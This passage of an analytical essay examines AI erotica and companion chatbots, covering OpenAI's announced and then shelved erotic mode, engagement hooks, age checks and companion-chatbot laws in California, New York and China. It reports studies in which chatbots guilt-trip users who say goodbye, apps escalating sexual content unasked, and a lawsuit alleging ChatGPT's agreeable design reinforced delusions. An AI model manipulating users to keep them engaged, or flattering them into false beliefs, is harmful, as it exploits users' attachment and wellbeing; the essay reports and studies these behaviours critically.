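A defender of AI erotica could reply that pornography sites also try to keep people watching. They can play the next video automatically and rank videos by what has kept a viewer watching before. Autoplay also shows viewers material they did not ask for, much as a chatbot does when it turns a conversation sexual. A fair comparison would test a companion app against a video site with all the features each uses to keep people there, and none of these studies did that. Pressure on people who try to leave is also older than chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues mention opt-out buttons labelled "No, I like paying full price".

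Still, autoplay relies on people doing nothing, whereas a chatbot's plea can make them feel that it would be rude not to answer. In the farewell experiment, the researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, but 43% also answered politely, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to talk again later. They had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes and knew it was software.

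The defender could also argue that companies could remove the hooks and keep the erotica. This is plainly true of many hooks. An erotic chatbot could accept a goodbye, wait for the user to ask before going further and show its prices at the start. Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 farewells. Luka did the reverse in 2023, removing the erotica but keeping the companion. Evidence against guilt trips or blurred pictures is therefore not evidence against erotic chat, and a law could in principle restrict one without restricting the other.

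Memory and responsiveness are harder to separate from the product. A companion that forgot its user every evening would be a different product, and one that did not respond would be no more interactive than a written story. The ChatGPT trial suggests that a warmer manner can lengthen conversations without any obvious trick. Some of the qualities that keep people talking may be the same ones that drew them to the app.

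Researchers could measure how much the hooks add to the time people spend by randomly giving adults who already use both media one of four products for two months. Two groups would use a video site, with or without autoplay and personalised recommendations. The other two would use an erotic chatbot, with or without clingy goodbyes, affection levels and unprompted advances. If the hooks explain why people spend longer on chatbots, people should spend about the same number of hours a week on the two versions without hooks. If they still spent more time on the chatbot, the conversation itself would explain some of the difference, and removing the hooks would eliminate only part of the extra time.

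## OpenAI's shelved erotic mode and the laws on companion chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, a general assistant, would write erotica for adults. Five months later it put the plan on hold, saying it wanted to research the effects first. Lawmakers in California, New York and China wrote laws without waiting for such research, but these mostly concern companionship rather than sex.

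### From the announcement to the hold

OpenAI banned erotica in late 2021, a year before it released ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, traces the ban partly to AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models. The game sometimes introduced sexual violence the player had not asked for and could turn a tame sexual prompt into a much more intense scene. OpenAI's moderation tools could not separate mainstream erotica from what the company wanted to forbid. Employees also feared that erotica would crowd out every other use of the platform.

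On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less enjoyable for people without mental health problems. He said verified adults would get erotica in December, under the principle of treating adult users like adults. According to PurePC's *Nowa polityka OpenAI. ChatGPT będzie mógł generować treści erotyczne*, OpenAI also planned to let users choose a ChatGPT that behaved like a friend.

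OpenAI did not launch the mode in December as planned. Shrivastava's *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* describes an internal "code red" memo in which Altman told teams to concentrate on the core product until the first quarter of 2026. In early March OpenAI postponed the mode again. In a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company said it was prioritising work on intelligence, personality, personalisation and "making the experience more proactive". These priorities are slightly odd if the worry is dependence, because an assistant that knows its user well and starts conversations is more like a companion, with or without sexual content.

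By then OpenAI had narrowed the plan to text, with no erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman described it to the Journal as smut rather than pornography. In January, the company's council of advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan, warning that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find a way to access it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

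On 26 March 2026 OpenAI confirmed it had put the mode on hold indefinitely. It still had not set a launch date in early September, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the existing limits on erotica remained. The new content controls OpenAI announced in November, described in The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, dealt with child sexual abuse material, not adult erotica.

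### Stated and reported reasons

OpenAI said it put the erotic mode on hold because it wanted "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company also pointed to a lack of hard data.

The other reasons come from people who spoke to reporters. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), an AFP report, says some employees doubted that the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". It also says that models trained on datasets that included sexual content produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out. Gus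 Hurwitz, a law scholar quoted in Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), saw "a pure business decision" by a company that did not want to scare off investors.

OpenAI's stated reason, the lack of evidence, is accurate, since nobody had run a long-term trial. But that was also true in October 2025, when Altman promised erotica within two months, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI changed its mind. The advisers may have persuaded the company to take the lack of evidence more seriously. Technical and commercial problems may instead have driven the decision, with the lack of research given as the most presentable reason. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

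### Lawful material and less careful services

The argument for an erotic mode is that adults may lawfully read and write erotica, so a company that sells writing software would need a better reason than discomfort to refuse help with a sex scene. Some OpenAI employees worried that the ban rested on the same logic once used to suppress other taboo subjects, such as LGBT content.

This is a moral premise, so it doesn't depend on any study of chatbots or pornography. It is a reason not to ban adults from using erotic chat, but it doesn't oblige any particular company to supply it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, rejects the premise. After Altman's post, it said that not even adults should have erotic role-play with chatbots, according to 404 Media.

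A second, more practical argument is that refusal sends people elsewhere. Fortune (2025) took the popularity of Character.AI and Replika as a sign of growing demand, and xAI had already launched its sexualised companion Ani. The Next Web describes a market for AI-made adult content made up of smaller companies that attract less scrutiny. Which service people use could matter. In the farewell tests, some companion apps answered most goodbyes manipulatively and one never did. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships and to remind users that they need people in the real world. If those measures work, someone who moved to ChatGPT from a manipulative companion app might well be better off.

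The argument about whether people would move relies on evidence from pornography. When Pornhub blocked whole states, only about a fifth of the affected viewing moved to sites that ignored the law. But those viewers lost something they already used, whereas ChatGPT has never officially offered erotica. Some of its users would never look for an erotic chatbot but would try one that appeared in an app they already had open.

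Launching the mode would therefore attract some people from worse services and create some new users, and its effect on total harm would depend on the proportions. Suppose erotic chat does 3 units of harm to a user of a careless service, 1 unit to a user of ChatGPT, and none to people who use neither. Each person who switches is spared 2 units, and each new user suffers 1. The launch would then reduce total harm only if more than a third of its users had switched. These numbers are invented and leave out whatever people enjoy or learn, but they illustrate that "they would do it anyway" has to be true of a sizeable share of users for the launch to reduce harm.

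### An assistant that already knows its user

The best argument against the plan is that ChatGPT is a general assistant. A video site has a record of what a viewer clicked on, but ChatGPT may also have information about a user's job, blood pressure and marriage, because he asked for help with them. If erotica made him more attached to ChatGPT, he would be more attached to the same system that gives him medical information and career advice. Research on pornography could not have revealed this effect, because pornography sites don't also serve as general assistants.

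An erotic mode in ChatGPT would also be harder to give up. The Character.AI user who kept reinstalling the app had been able to delete it, but someone who needs ChatGPT for work would have to keep using it. OpenAI could deal with much of this problem by offering a lock on the erotic mode that users couldn't undo for a month, as gamblers can exclude themselves from betting sites. A lock would not help someone who was growing dependent but didn't want to stop.

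Commentators disagree about whether erotica is the real danger. Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote after Altman's announcement that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. According to 404 Media, she was more worried about the relationships, because they seemed to make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, treated erotic content as a form of emotional engagement too when she spoke to Fortune.

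The Replika research gives Askell's distinction some support, because people expected to mourn a companion that turned cold even when sex never came up. Nobody has tested whether erotica deepens the attachment. If Askell is right, a company that bans sex scenes while making its assistant friendlier and more proactive has kept the more worrying feature. Eight state attorneys general raised a similar concern in a lawsuit they filed against OpenAI in October 2026. According to The Indian Express, they allege that ChatGPT's agreeable and engaging design earns users' trust and reinforces delusions. ChatGPT had no erotic mode at the time, and no court has yet tested the allegations.

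### Where the feared risks come from

OpenAI's staff had listed four risks of the text-only mode, according to documents the Journal reviewed. The evidence for each risk comes from a different source.

The concern about emotional overreliance is the one most plausibly based on research about interaction, specifically the Replika surveys and the four-week ChatGPT trial, but neither shows that long conversations cause dependence.

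The fear of "a drive toward more extreme or taboo content" comes largely from research on tolerance to pornography, where the long-term evidence is mostly self-reported. AI Dungeon is a better reason to worry because the software itself raised the intensity, and reviewers later complained that Replika did the same. But this is a product fault that developers can try to correct, and it doesn't show that users will come to need stronger material.

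The concern about compulsive use rests partly on research into pornography. Surveys have counted people who struggle to control their pornography use, but for erotic chat there are first-hand accounts and no reliable rate. The investor Mark Cuban responded to Altman's announcement by saying, "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and that is still a fair summary. The only direct evidence for the last risk, that chat will crowd out offline relationships, is weak and comes from the year-long study of Character.AI users.

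The text-only limit also relied on an assumption from pornography, that pictures are more serious than words. This is right for some harms, since a text chat can't produce a fake nude photograph of a colleague. The limit also had a legal advantage. Punto Informatico's *Modalità adulti di ChatGPT* reports that the UK's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica. But the limit does little about dependence, because people form attachments to companion chatbots through written conversation.

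OpenAI's promised research could settle some of this, but the effects of erotica inside a general assistant are hard to study while no general assistant like ChatGPT offers it to volunteers. The company could recruit adults whose age it has verified by document, give a random half of them access for six months and make the rest wait. Outside researchers would need to run the trial, since OpenAI would profit from a reassuring result. They would also need to record what else participants used, to distinguish people who had switched from another service from people new to erotic chat.

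### Laws about who gets in

One objection to the erotic mode was that minors might get access to it. OpenAI planned to keep them out by predicting age from behaviour, but at one point the system misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that error rate about 12 million of them would have got in. Tom's Guide also reports complaints from adults whom the system took for teenagers. Even a perfect age check would not have addressed the advisers' worry about dependence.

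American pornography laws address only the first of these problems. Texas's House Bill 1181, which is typical, requires a commercial website to verify visitors' ages if "more than one-third" of its material is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld that requirement in June 2025. Once an adult has passed the check, the law requires nothing more of the site for that visitor, however long they stay.

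The same Texas statute also required pornography sites to display health warnings, one of which called pornography "potentially biologically addictive". A federal appeals court blocked the warnings in 2024 but let the age checks stand. The legislature had claimed more than the science could support, because researchers are divided over whether compulsive sexual behaviour is an addiction.

### Laws about what happens during use

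Companion laws mostly regulate the conversation itself. California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed the day before Altman's announcement, took effect in January 2026. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025 and covers systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters.

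China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The table uses the draft, and the final wording may differ.

| Law | Duty | Covers adults? | About sexual content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Check visitors' ages | Only at the door | Yes |
| California | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled | Yes | No |
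| California | Maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Yes | No |
| California | Remind users "at least every three hours" to take a break | No, known minors only | No |
| California | Take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against telling the user to engage in sexual conduct | No, known minors only | Yes |
| New York | State that the user is "not communicating with a human", at the start and every three hours | Yes | No |
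| New York | Maintain a protocol on suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Yes | No |
| China (draft) | Prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use | Yes | No |
| China (draft) | Watch for dependence and intervene | Yes | No |
| China (draft) | Let users of emotional companions leave without obstruction | Yes | No |
| China (draft) | Don't generate obscene material | Yes | Yes |

New York does not require the opening notice more than once a day. Its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, while in California an injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

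For adults, the two American companion laws have no rule specifically about sex, so the same duties apply whether or not the companion is erotic. This is close to Askell's view that the relationship matters more, although the legislators were responding largely to suicides, not to research on attachment.

The notices may not do much. Telling people that a chatbot is artificial can correct a false belief, but most of the attached users in these studies didn't have one. The Taiwanese patient had designed his five lovers himself, and the volunteers who wrote polite replies to Jessie's pleas knew they were talking to software.

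The timing also misses much heavy use. Ruth, the invented hospital worker who writes explicit scenes for three hours most evenings, would see New York's notice when she started and perhaps again just before she stopped. In California she would see none, because she is an adult and nobody has misled her. China's draft would have interrupted her after two hours, but it would also have banned the scenes if the authorities judged them obscene.

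Only the Chinese draft deals directly with chatbots that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. It required a companion service to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and it barred providers from designing the service to create dependence or replace social contact. An early version of the California bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, as in slot machines, but legislators removed that clause before passing the bill. The exit rule seems better aimed than a reminder that the chatbot is artificial, which the volunteers who stayed with Jessie did not need. It might be difficult to enforce in role-play, where a character who begs the user to stay could be following the user's own plot.

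Some products could be covered by only one of the two kinds of law. If ChatGPT had launched its erotic mode, sexual material would probably have made up far less than a third of its output, so a law like the Texas one might not have applied, though it is unclear how anyone would count material that doesn't exist until a user asks for it. The companion laws might still have covered ChatGPT, at least in California, where the exemption is for bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. An erotic chatbot that forgets each user at the end of the session might have to check ages in Texas but not have to give adult users in New York any notice, because New York's definition of a companion includes remembering users.
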